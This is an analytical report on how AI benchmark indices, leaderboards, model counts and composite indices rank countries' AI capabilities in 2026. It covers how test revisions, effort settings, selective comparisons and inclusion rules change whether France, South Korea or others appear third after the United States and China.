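How large a gap between models looks depends on the form of the scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The scores tracked the logarithm of task length well (R² of 0.85). At the time, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which looks small beside GPT-5's score of 2.65. By their formula, though, a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to tasks about twice as long. The order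 of the models is the same on either scale, so rankings of this kind are more reliable for the order of models than for the size of the gaps between them.

GPT-5.5 Pro's interval, 158.4 to 170.3, slightly overlaps that of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model that scores 153.2 with an interval of 150.8 to 160.4. This overlap doesn't mean that the two models may be equally good. Epoch AI's published data also give GPT-5 an interval, 147.3 to 156.3, although GPT-5 is a fixed point under the current method and so should have no uncertainty. The published intervals probably come from a different way of fixing the scale, and they may include uncertainty about the scale itself, which affects all models together. If so, a direct comparison of two models is more certain than their intervals suggest.

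For countries with few models, the rule for including a model may matter more than any of the factors above. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. A Korean or Emirati model that few people have tested will have no score, however good it is. So a country's absence from Epoch's index is weak evidence about the quality of its models.

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, but they kept the assumption because it was simple. To test it, they checked how well the formula predicted real scores. The fit was good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores (average R² of 0.81) and somewhat worse for those with more than 25 (0.71). Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images.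 Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A country whose developers specialise, for example in legal work or Arabic, will look weaker on any single scale than it is in its own field.

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index together with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The firm describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across its own evaluations, and shows each model at whichever effort setting scores highest. The mathematics above applies to this index too, so it also has no natural zero. The Epoch index combines Epoch AI's own tests with results that other people have published, often with different set-ups for different models. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, runs its own tests, which should make the scores more consistent but ties the Progress Index to one firm's choice of tasks.

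### The same two models on two scales

The choice of scale can change how large the performance gap between the United States and China appears. In 2026 Stanford HAI concluded from the Arena ratings that this gap had "effectively closed". Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, from China's Z.ai, allow a check on that conclusion because Arena and Epoch AI both scored them and their developers released them within a week of each other in February 2026. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model on Arena and GLM-5 was the top open-weight model.

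Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena and GLM-5 had 1,454, so voters would have preferred the American model about 57% of the time. On the Epoch index they had 155.6 and 146.5, a gap nearly half as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would solve about 89% of the puzzles and GLM-5 about 56%. On WeirdML it predicts 69% and 52%.

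These are predictions, not test results, but the contrast is large. This is probably because both models can easily handle most of what people ask on a voting site, so the votes depend on tone and clarity. The Arena result is still useful for choosing a chatbot for ordinary questions. But it is poor evidence of which country can build models for hard technical work, and "effectively closed" was too strong a conclusion to draw from it.

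### From model scores to a country ranking

To rank countries by test score, analysts choose one version of one index, assign each model to a country under a stated rule, and sort the countries by their highest score. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of leading models by country built this way. The following table for December 2026 uses version 5 of the Intelligence Index and assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

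| Place | Country | Best model on version 5.0 (27 October to 2 November) | Score | Latest top score on any version 5 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2, version 5.0.1, November) |
| 2 | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, version 5.0, 27 October) |
| 3 | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 26 (Mistral Large 4, version 5.0.2, late November) |

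The last column mixes minor versions of the test, which is probably harmless. Large 4 scored 26 on versions 5.0, 5.0.1 and 5.0.2, even though 5.0.2 replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a newer edition. Mixing dates distorts the comparison more. The American entry in that column is 19 points from the Chinese one, but one model dates from November and the other from October. The gap between the two countries' best models on the same day was 12 points. These scores don't show whether a country's rank would hold under a bigger change of test.

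France's third place is based on the October ranking, in which the best model from every other country, including South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, scored below Large 4's 38 points on version 4.3.2. A new release from any of them could change the order from third place down without affecting the first two.

A table of each country's best model leaves out the models behind it, and the United States, China and France differ widely in how strong those are. Without Anthropic, the American score on 27 October would have dropped by only one point, to the 57 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Without Moonshot AI, China would have dropped from 46 to 32, the score of both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. In France, even Mistral's own models range from 26 for Large 4 to 5 for Medium 3.5. A failed training run at Mistral, or its takeover by a foreign company, could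 remove France from the table for a long time, while the same event at an American company would hardly change the American score.

The method merges each country's companies into a single entry, so third place among countries does not mean third place in the industry. On version 5.0, at least six companies had a better model than Mistral's (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai), which put Mistral seventh among companies at best. On version 4.3.2, Downing counted at least five Chinese open models, from four companies, ahead of the Large 4 preview.

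The table also favors the most expensive way of running a model. It lists American models at maximum effort, which cost $10.04 per index task for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at $1.27 per task, is a better comparison for most buyers. The finished Large 4 costs more and scores less than half as many points, so a ranking that accounted for price would put France further behind.

A ministry that needs to run a model on its own machines would leave out every closed model. On 27 October, Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best Chinese models that anyone could download had 32 points. Large 4, whose weights Mistral has since released, has 26. Among downloadable models, the French model was 6 points behind China's best instead of 20.

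## Why a country's place changes when the test changes

The ranking that put France third uses the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis revised repeatedly in 2026. The firm lists nine versions between January and November, four of them introduced in September, and it added a tenth, version 5.0.2, on 24 November. Each revision moved some models much more than others, so a country's position could change without anyone releasing a new model.

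### The same models on different versions

| Model | Country | 4.0 (March) | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.3 series (autumn) | 5.0 to 5.0.2 (since 27 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | – | – | 52.7 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | – | – | 44.8 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | China | – | 53 | – | 23 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | – | 52 | – | 20 |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | – | 45 | – | 19 |
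| Mistral Large 4 Preview | France | – | – | 38.4 | 25 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | – | 47 | 33.6 | no score |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | – | – | 9 | no score |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 | – | 11 | 4 |

Most of these scores fell because the tests got harder. Models had begun to get nearly everything right on the old tests, so Artificial Analysis kept replacing them. After the January revision, the best models scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. The pseudonymous blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in August 2026, although the leading models had clearly improved. By datamager's calculation, one version change moved scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for the worst-hit model.

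Version 5 widened the gaps between models more than it lowered scores overall. GPT-6 Astra gained about 4 points, while GLM-5.3 and the Large 4 preview each lost about 13. The autumn figures for these three come from Journal du Net, and Astra's may be for a lower effort setting, which would explain part of its rise. Some of the changes helped the strongest models. Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which every model scores low, and it now lets models run code on the physics test, CritPt.

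Motif 3, from the South Korean startup Motif Technologies, did badly in two successive revisions of the index. In August it had 47 points on version 4.1.1, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *모티프3, 글로벌 성능 평가에서 SK텔레콤·LG AI연구원 앞질러*, ahead of the Chinese MiniMax-M3 and well ahead of its three rivals in the government's foundation model competition, which had 37, 35 and 31. (Motif still lost the competition, where the index counted for only a quarter of the marks.) By the end of November, the page *Motif 3* from Opper, a company that sells access to many models, listed it at 33.6 on the "previous version" of the index, meaning the 4.3 series.

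Motif's results on individual tests, which Opper also lists, explain much of this drop. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which Motif scored 83%, and added two tests of office work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which together carry a quarter of the total weight. Motif's rating of 992 on AA-Briefcase converts to about 25%, and it scored 5% on GDP.pdf, so it earned 4.2 of a possible 25 points on the two tests. It averaged about 39% on the rest of the index, and at that rate it would have earned nearly 10 points on the two new tests. They therefore probably account for 5 or 6 of the 13 points that Motif lost.

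Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from the end of October has no version 5 score for Motif 3 or its three rivals in the competition. Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta)* page notes that the beta has no public API through which testers could send it tasks, which may be one reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the leaderboard gives a measured speed for Upstage's Solar Pro 4 but no score.

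On version 5, the three Chinese models in the table that had between 45 and 53 points in August kept 38% to 43% of their August scores. If Motif did the same, it would have roughly 18 to 20 points, about level with K2 Horizon 375B from Abu Dhabi (18) and behind Large 4 (26). But a chart of countries by version 5 score will leave South Korea out, and a reader could easily mistake its absence for a low score.

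Mistral Small 4 scored 27 points in March, according to an Artificial Analysis post that appears on OKX's *Trending topics*. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* page placed it among the leading open-weight models of its size, with 11 points against a median of 8. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* page called the same, unchanged model "below average", with 4 points against a median that rounds to 4.

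### Why the gap between open and closed models grew

The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader has varied in the same way. In June it was 9 points on version 4.1, with GLM-5.2 at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 60, according to the data in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). It was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. New open models explain some of the narrowing over the summer, but the widening in October came with the new tests. This matters for France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates because their best-known models mostly have open weights.

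One reading is that developers of open models had tuned them to public tests, either by training on the published questions or by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued that building such tasks is easy for any public benchmark. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. If this reading is right, the private questions that now make up 60% of the index removed an unearned advantage.

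The other reading is that the new mix rewards long, expensive agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools to finish a task. Such tests had 40% of the weight in version 4.3 and have 60% in version 5, or 70% counting CritPt, where models can now run code. Effort settings also matter more. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort grew from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap grew from 20 to 29.

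Sorting the results of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 by the kind of test allows a check on both readings.

| Test | Questions | Kind of work | In version 4.3? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | Agentic | Yes | below 67% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | Agentic | No | 59% | 34% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | Agentic | No | 46% | 28% or less |
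| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private | Physics problems with a code tool | Older edition | 61% | 45% |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | Exam without tools | Older edition | 68% | 37% |

Neither private questions nor agentic work appears to be the main cause of Kimi's uneven results. Kimi leads on one public test, but its two largest deficits are also on public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond is an ordinary exam that involves no agentic work, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 is agentic and Kimi beats every other model on it.

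The results in these five rows fit better with whether a test is new or recently revised. Kimi leads on the only one of the five that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged from version 4.3. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same pattern over a longer period, in which leading labs jump ahead on a new kind of task, others work out how they did it, and the gap closes until the next kind of test arrives. Developers of open models may well have aimed their training at tests like Terminal-Bench, but that isn't cheating if the skill carries over to real work. Their low scores on the newer tests suggest that it carries over only partly.

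There is some direct evidence against simple memorisation. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy. Scores fell by an average of 2 points, with a median drop of 0.6. This is a weak check because the published questions made up only a tenth of the old set, but a large memorisation effect should have produced a larger drop. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop developers from practising on similar tasks.

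Higher spending per answer does not fully explain why American models were ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort scored 46, the same as Kimi, but cost $0.36 per task, compared with $3.68 for Kimi.

A less obvious change penalised models that can't process images. The old exam in the index had only text questions, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include images. Artificial Analysis gives a text-only model just the words of each question and still grades it on all 1,000. The image questions are worth 2.7 index points, and Motif 3's beta, which accepts only text, would lose most of those points.

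For hard technical work, the 12-point gap is probably a better guide than the 3-point one, because the new tests separate strong models more clearly. The wider gap doesn't mean that open models got worse in October, or that a government whose model dropped 13 points overnight has fallen that far behind.

### Effort settings and rows in a leaderboard

Artificial Analysis gives each effort setting of a model its own row on its leaderboard. At the end of October the leaderboard ranked 83 entries, five of them for Claude Opus 5.5, and Mistral Large 4 at high effort was 54th. In the same table, Mistral Large 4 was 25th if each model is counted only once, at its best setting. Mistral was 14th among developers, and France was third among countries.

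A model can also outscore a famous rival because the two were run at different effort settings. Large 4 scored 26 at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 25 at low effort, so Large 4's maker could truthfully announce that it had outscored Sonnet, even though Sonnet scored 54 at maximum effort. For most models, more effort raises the score by many points, though Grok 4.7 scored 35 at "high" and 34 at "xhigh". The setting normally appears in brackets after the model's name, and a press release that omits it for a rival deserves suspicion.

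### Previews, estimates and old scores

Leaderboards often include models that most people can't use yet. At the end of October, the top entry was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 59 points, though Google had opened it only to selected users. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were still unreleased when Artificial Analysis named it the top open-weight model in the announcement of version 5. The firm's leaderboard from the same week listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the top open-weight model instead. The best open model was therefore either 12 or 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, depending on whether a model counts as open when its weights have only been promised.

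The October claims for Mistral's model had the same weakness. Artificial Analysis still lists the Large 4 preview as proprietary, so Mistral was comparing a model that nobody could download with open-weight models. The finished version, which anyone can download, costs about half as much per task as the preview. Readers can look for the words "preview" or "beta", check for a download link, and repeat the comparison once the final model is out.

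Some scores are estimates, not measurements. A chart in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4* is labelled "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". Other sites also keep displaying scores from older versions of an index. In late November, Opper ranked Motif 3 108th of 524 models using its old score, a month after the index had changed. Any figure without a version number might be an estimate or out of date.

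### Chosen rivals and filters

In July 2025 Upstage announced that its Solar Pro 2 was the only Korean "frontier model" on the Intelligence Index, and Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea* reported that it had outperformed GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. Both rivals were only three months old, but the comparison left out o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had released in the same month as GPT-4.1. Readers can check such claims by finding the best model each named company had on that date. If the announcement uses a different model for comparison, the reason is usually that the company's best model scored higher than the new one.

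Narrow categories can make a model look stronger, just as weak rivals can. The "frontier" that Mistral's Large 3 joined in December 2025 covered only open models without step-by-step reasoning. By October 2026, Large 3 scored 9 points, below the median of 12 for open non-reasoning models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*.

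Artificial Analysis builds some of these filters into its pages. It compares an open-weight model only with other open-weight models in the same size class, such as 40 to 150 billion parameters, and a closed model only with others in its price range. A developer can therefore move a closed model into an easier class by charging less, without changing the model. In August, Motif 3 scored 47 points, which placed it sixth of 104 open-weight models of its size. That sounds much better than saying it was 5 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, at maximum effort, which was also true.

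Filtering by country also changes a model's place. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on 30 April the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from China, and the best two from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Excluding Chinese models therefore moved an American model from eleventh or lower to first. If American models were excluded too, a model from a third country would rank first.

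A page comparing open models may list only some of them. Large 4 is eighth in the table on Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison from 22 November, but the table leaves out several Chinese models with higher scores, including MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, Step 5 Preview and GLM-5.3-Flash. With those three included, Large 4 would be eleventh at best. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists twelve models by Progress Index score, from 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro down to 318, and Large 4 is not among them.

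A country can also rank first on a measure other than intelligence. At the end of October, the two cheapest models per index task were K2 Horizon 375B from Abu Dhabi, which scored 18 for intelligence, and Command A+ from Canada's Cohere, which scored 6. Both cost $0.00, presumably because their developers were giving access away. K2 Horizon was also the second-fastest model on the list. The more qualifiers a headline puts between "best" and "model", the more useful it is to remove them one at a time and check the model's rank each time.

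### Tests mostly in English

The Intelligence Index's tests are mostly in English, so it is a poor measure of how well a model handles Korean, Arabic or French. Kyunghyang Shinmun made this point about the August results, which did not measure Korean. Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual index that covers 16 languages, including those three, but it uses only one test, Global-MMLU-Lite, which has about 400 four-option multiple-choice questions per language.

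That is fairly thin evidence of how well a model handles Korean. Guessing earns about 25%, and at a score around 80% the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points between two models could easily be luck. The questions test knowledge, and a model could answer them well while writing stiff or ungrammatical Korean. A claim that a national model is the best in its own language needs a test in that language, preferably with native speakers judging longer pieces of writing. The comparison should also use current foreign models, because the newest American models may be better at Korean than last year's Korean models.

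### Private variants on Arena

Arena has no answers to memorise, but developers can still choose which of their models to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, April 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the best variant gives a fairly small benefit on its own. Under the same assumptions as before, the benefit grows from about 15 rating points with ten variants to about 20 with 27. A 20-point gain means 3 extra votes in every 100 against an equal rival, which could swap two neighbours in the ranking but could not lift a weak model to the top.

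The paper's other finding is more worrying for smaller countries. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use this data to learn what Arena's voters ask and like. In one experiment, training on it more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style questions. The experiment shows the most a developer could gain, but not how much any company did gain.

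Several of the authors worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they had an interest in the result. Arena disputed the paper's figures and account of the rules. It said that any developer could submit variants, that it listed only models the public could use, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could check them. It agreed to change how it chooses which models to show voters.

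The Llama 4 case suggests that the critics had a point. An experimental version tuned for conversation took second place on Arena in April 2025, while the version Meta released for download ranked around thirtieth. Arena then said it would tighten its policies. A reader can check that the name on the leaderboard exactly matches the name of the model on sale or available for download. Waiting a few weeks after a launch for more votes to come in also helps.

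## Rankings that count models or national resources

Many country rankings use no test scores. Those that count models mostly rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

### What makes a model notable

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater
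- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a judgment by Epoch's staff that it is as notable as the others

Few new models from smaller countries can reach 5,000 citations or a million users, so they can probably qualify most easily on cost. Upstage used 2 million chip-hours for Solar Open 2, which would cost $4 to $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. This is well above the $1 million minimum, but the 1% rule sets a higher one once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million. If that model cost more than $400 to $600 million, Solar Open 2 would not qualify on cost and would have to qualify another way, such as by staff judgment. The threshold therefore rises whenever an American company trains a model that costs more than any before it.

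"State of the art" is also a loose criterion. A model meets it if it was once the best at one task of genuine interest, and a benchmark can qualify with ten submissions from three research groups. The list includes weather and medical models as well as language models.

The criteria have changed over time, so counts from different years may follow different rules. Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. Epoch AI still gave the lower citation figure on its main data page in July 2026.

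Epoch AI's database has two other subsets that people confuse with its list of notable models. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, and large-scale models as those trained with at least 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 58 times that many operations to train Kimi K2.5, so a country with ten large-scale models could have ten that are small by current standards.

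### Stanford's counts by country

The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index came out in April 2026 and counts Epoch's notable models from 2025.

| Country | Released in 2024 (2025 edition) | Released in 2025 (April 2026) | Released in 2025 (reported in June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| France | 3 | 1 | – |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | – |

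The 2024 figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*, and the June figures from 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*. France was third in one year and, with two fewer models, level with Hong Kong, Canada and the United Kingdom the next.

South Korea's count rose from five to eight because its science ministry asked Stanford to check it again. Digital Today reports that the ministry had found omissions. Four of the eight models are from LG AI Research, and one of those, EXAONE Path 2.0, analyses pathology images. The list in The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* also includes models from NC AI and Naver Cloud, the two teams the ministry had dropped from its own competition in January. A model can therefore meet Epoch's criteria for notability even if the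 government that funded it found it too weak or not independent enough.

Late additions substantially affect every country's count. The 2025 edition's country figures for 2024 add up to about 62 models, while the 2026 edition gives a total of 98 for the same year. Some of the increase may come from changed criteria, but Stanford HAI warns that Epoch keeps adding older models. These additions undermine one of the 2026 edition's main findings, that fewer notable models came out in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). When Stanford took its snapshot on 12 February 2026, Epoch had had more than a year to complete its 2024 list but only six weeks to complete its 2025 list.

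A count of notable models doesn't measure how capable they are. In the tally by organisation, LG AI Research and China's DeepSeek each had four notable models in 2025, more than Moonshot AI or Meta (three each). But in August 2026, LG's newest model scored 31 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, while DeepSeek's newest scored 53.

A count is more useful for measuring how many developers in a country are doing serious work. Money Today (2026) interprets South Korea's third place this way, as a sign that the country has several competitive models, not that one of them matches the leaders. That interpretation was reasonable in August, and a single model's score could not have shown it.

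### "Only three countries"

On 11 August 2026 the South Korean science ministry announced that Epoch AI had listed all four models from the ministry's foundation model competition as notable. *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, adds that only the United States, China and South Korea had notable models from 2026 at that point. OhmyNews repeated the statement a week later in its report on the competition's results.

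The statement may well have described the list accurately on that day, but it is much weaker as a description of the world. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but says that less prominent ones can take months. By August, Mistral had released Mistral Small 4, and the Abu Dhabi institute had released K2 Think V2. If they were missing, Epoch's staff may have judged them not notable or may not have assessed them yet, and readers can't tell which from the list.

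Governments can also influence how quickly their models appear. Epoch invites people to report missing models, and South Korea's ministry had already obtained a correction from Stanford in April. A country whose officials watch the list will tend to look better on it than one where nobody does, even if their models are equally good.

Since October, the claim has been unsafe to repeat for 2026 as a whole. Mistral used at least two and a half times as many chip-hours for Large 4 as Upstage did for Solar Open 2, on chips of the same generation. If Solar Open 2 is notable, Large 4 probably is too. Readers can check the claim by downloading Epoch's data file and filtering it for notable models published in 2026. Epoch updates the file daily, so the result needs a date beside it.

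### High by count, low by best score

Canada's position can differ greatly between the two kinds of ranking. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 used Epoch's data up to May 2026 to calculate each economy's share of AI models. VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới đến từ những nền kinh tế nào?* reports shares of 50% for the United States, 24% for China, 5.2% for the United Kingdom and 3.1% for Canada, with no other economy above 2.3%. This put Canada fourth, ahead of France.

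On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Command A+ from Canada's Cohere scored 6 and France's Mistral Large 4 scored 26.

The most likely explanation is that Epoch's database goes back to 1950, and Canadian universities did some of the most important early work on neural networks. AlexNet, the University of Toronto's 2012 image classifier, counts as one model, just as a language model from 2026 does. Britain's third place also reflects older work, since Stanford found only one notable British model for 2025. A cumulative share is a good guide to where AI research has happened, but it is little help in judging who can build a strong model this year.

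### Composite indices

Some rankings combine money, researchers, chips and electricity into national scores rather than looking mainly at models. The consultancy BCG (2026) compared the United States, China and a group of middle powers (other countries with economic or technical weight) on 19 indicators under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute.

For most indicators, BCG divides a country's value by the highest value in the data set, so the leader gets 1 and a country with half as much gets 0.5. It then averages the indicators under each heading. It does not adjust for population because it considers supplying AI largely a matter of scale. This favours blocs such as the European Union, which BCG treats as one entry and calls the strongest middle power. A single member state might not rank above Japan or South Korea.

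The choice of indicators matters a great deal, and compute is the clearest example. BCG uses two indicators there:

- Data centre capacity. The United States has about 50 gigawatts and China 31, so China gets roughly 0.62.
- Access to advanced AI chips. A country with no formal barriers gets 1, and the tightest export controls bring the score down to 0.5, which is presumably China's.

China's average is then about 0.56. A country with no data centres but unrestricted access to chips would score 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. That is almost the same as China, which is an odd result for a measure of computing power.

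Total data centre capacity also overstates China's AI resources, because much of it is not for AI. BCG acknowledges this and says that comparable figures for AI computing were not publicly available. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now estimates, from customs records and domestic chip production, that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Using that ratio instead of data centre capacity would lower China's compute score from 0.56 to about 0.32. All other countries share the remaining 18%, a figure that seems more informative than any of the composite scores.

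BCG also publishes a separate ranking, the AI Maturity Matrix, which rates more than 75 economies on how exposed they are to AI and how ready they are to use it. 민 (2026), in *한국, 세계 최상위 'AI 선도국' 첫 진입*, reports that South Korea and Japan joined the top group in October 2026, alongside the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada. France is not in the group, although it had the best model outside the United States and China that month. BCG's other comparison lists South Korea among the countries with "narrower strengths", mainly because of its memory chips. The claim that BCG ranks South Korea among the AI leaders is therefore true of the Matrix but not really of the other comparison.

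Several of these rankings also share data. BCG's 19 indicators include Epoch's notable models and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Stanford's counts come from the same list of notable models. A country may place near the top of three rankings partly because of the same few entries in one database, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Which models developers choose

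Downloads of open-weight models seem a more practical measure, though a rough one, since an automated system that fetches the same model every night can add to the total each time. BCG reports that Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in late 2025, but it gives no share for any third country.

Better figures exist for South Korea. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August. Of these, 49.3% started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 46.8%. The American share had been 79.5% in 2023, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new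 releases*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

So developers in the country ranked third by count mostly built on other countries' models. The three shares add up to about 100%, so French and Emirati models must have had almost no share, unless the study left them out.

These figures count uploads, although the headline suggests they count services, so a student's experiment counts as much as a bank's chatbot. Price also affects which base model developers choose. According to the study, output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top-tier models, and a full benchmark run cost about a quarter as much. A base model can be popular because it is cheap, adaptable and good enough, even if it is not the best.

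### The best MMLU score by country

Our World in Data's chart *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* no longer works as a ranking by quality. It shows each country's best result on MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects.

The main trouble is that the best models now get nearly everything right, which narrows the gap in scores between countries. The formula behind the Epoch index shows this effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5 has 150 points on that index and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. If GPT-5 scored 50% on a test with a slope of 0.08, the value for WeirdML, Fable should score about 87%. If the test were easy enough for GPT-5 to score 90%, Fable should score about 98%. The same difference in capability shrinks from 37 percentage points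 to 8. Questions with wrong answer keys compress the top scores further.

The chart's design adds to the problem. It plots a point only when a country sets a new record, so a country's line can rise but never fall. Once the leaders are close to the maximum, any country that keeps improving will seem to catch up, even if it is falling further behind on harder tests. The chart also mixes results from models given example questions first with results from models given none. It groups France, Germany and the United Kingdom as "Europe", so the chart cannot settle a claim about any one of them. The version from 30 January 2026 predates every model in the autumn's rankings.

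### Who is third, and at what

| Ranking | Who comes after the United States and China | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 (October 2026) | France | How good is each country's best model on these tests? |
| Stanford HAI, notable models from 2025 | South Korea | Where are several developers building substantial models? |
| World Bank, share of models up to May 2026 | United Kingdom | Where has AI research happened over the decades? |
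| BCG, inputs to AI supply (2026) | European Union | Who has the money, people and infrastructure to build AI? |
| BCG, AI Maturity Matrix (October 2026) | Five countries in the top group | Which economies are ready to use AI? |
| Base models of Korean uploads (2026) | South Korea, with 15% | Whose models do Korean developers build on? |
| Best MMLU score (January 2026) | Too compressed to rank | Which countries have had a model with broad exam knowledge? |

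## Europe and Canada

France ranks third on the Intelligence Index through one company, Mistral. The two other well-known commercial developers in Europe and Canada, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere, have agreed to merge. Publicly funded teams in Switzerland and the European Union also build models, mostly to promote openness and support languages that commercial developers neglect.

### Mistral up to Large 3

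Three researchers who had known each other since university founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where Lample had helped lead the Llama project. Four weeks later, before they had a product, they raised €105 million, a European record at the time, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje*. They then released their first model by posting a free download link on X.

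Mistral has not always released its best models openly. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, backed by the French and German governments, won lighter EU rules for foundation models. Mistral then signed a partnership with Microsoft, which the European Commission examined under competition law, and released its next model as a closed model.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, was open again. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell the model. The company said the model matched the best open models of its kind on general requests. Voters on Arena ranked it second among open models that answer without step-by-step reasoning and sixth among all open models.

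Ten months later, Large 3 scored 9 points on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, against 38 for the preview of Large 4. This is compatible with its Arena result, because a model that answers immediately can write something voters like but is at a serious disadvantage on the long technical tasks that fill the index. Better rivals had also come out in the meantime. At the end of October 2026, Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated and pointed its customers to Large 4.

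### How Mistral trained and released Large 4

Mistral trained the model for two months in its own European data centres and serves the public version from the same infrastructure. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* adds that the training data covered every official EU language, and that companies in finance, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and shipping took part in development. The model accepts text and images but produces only text.

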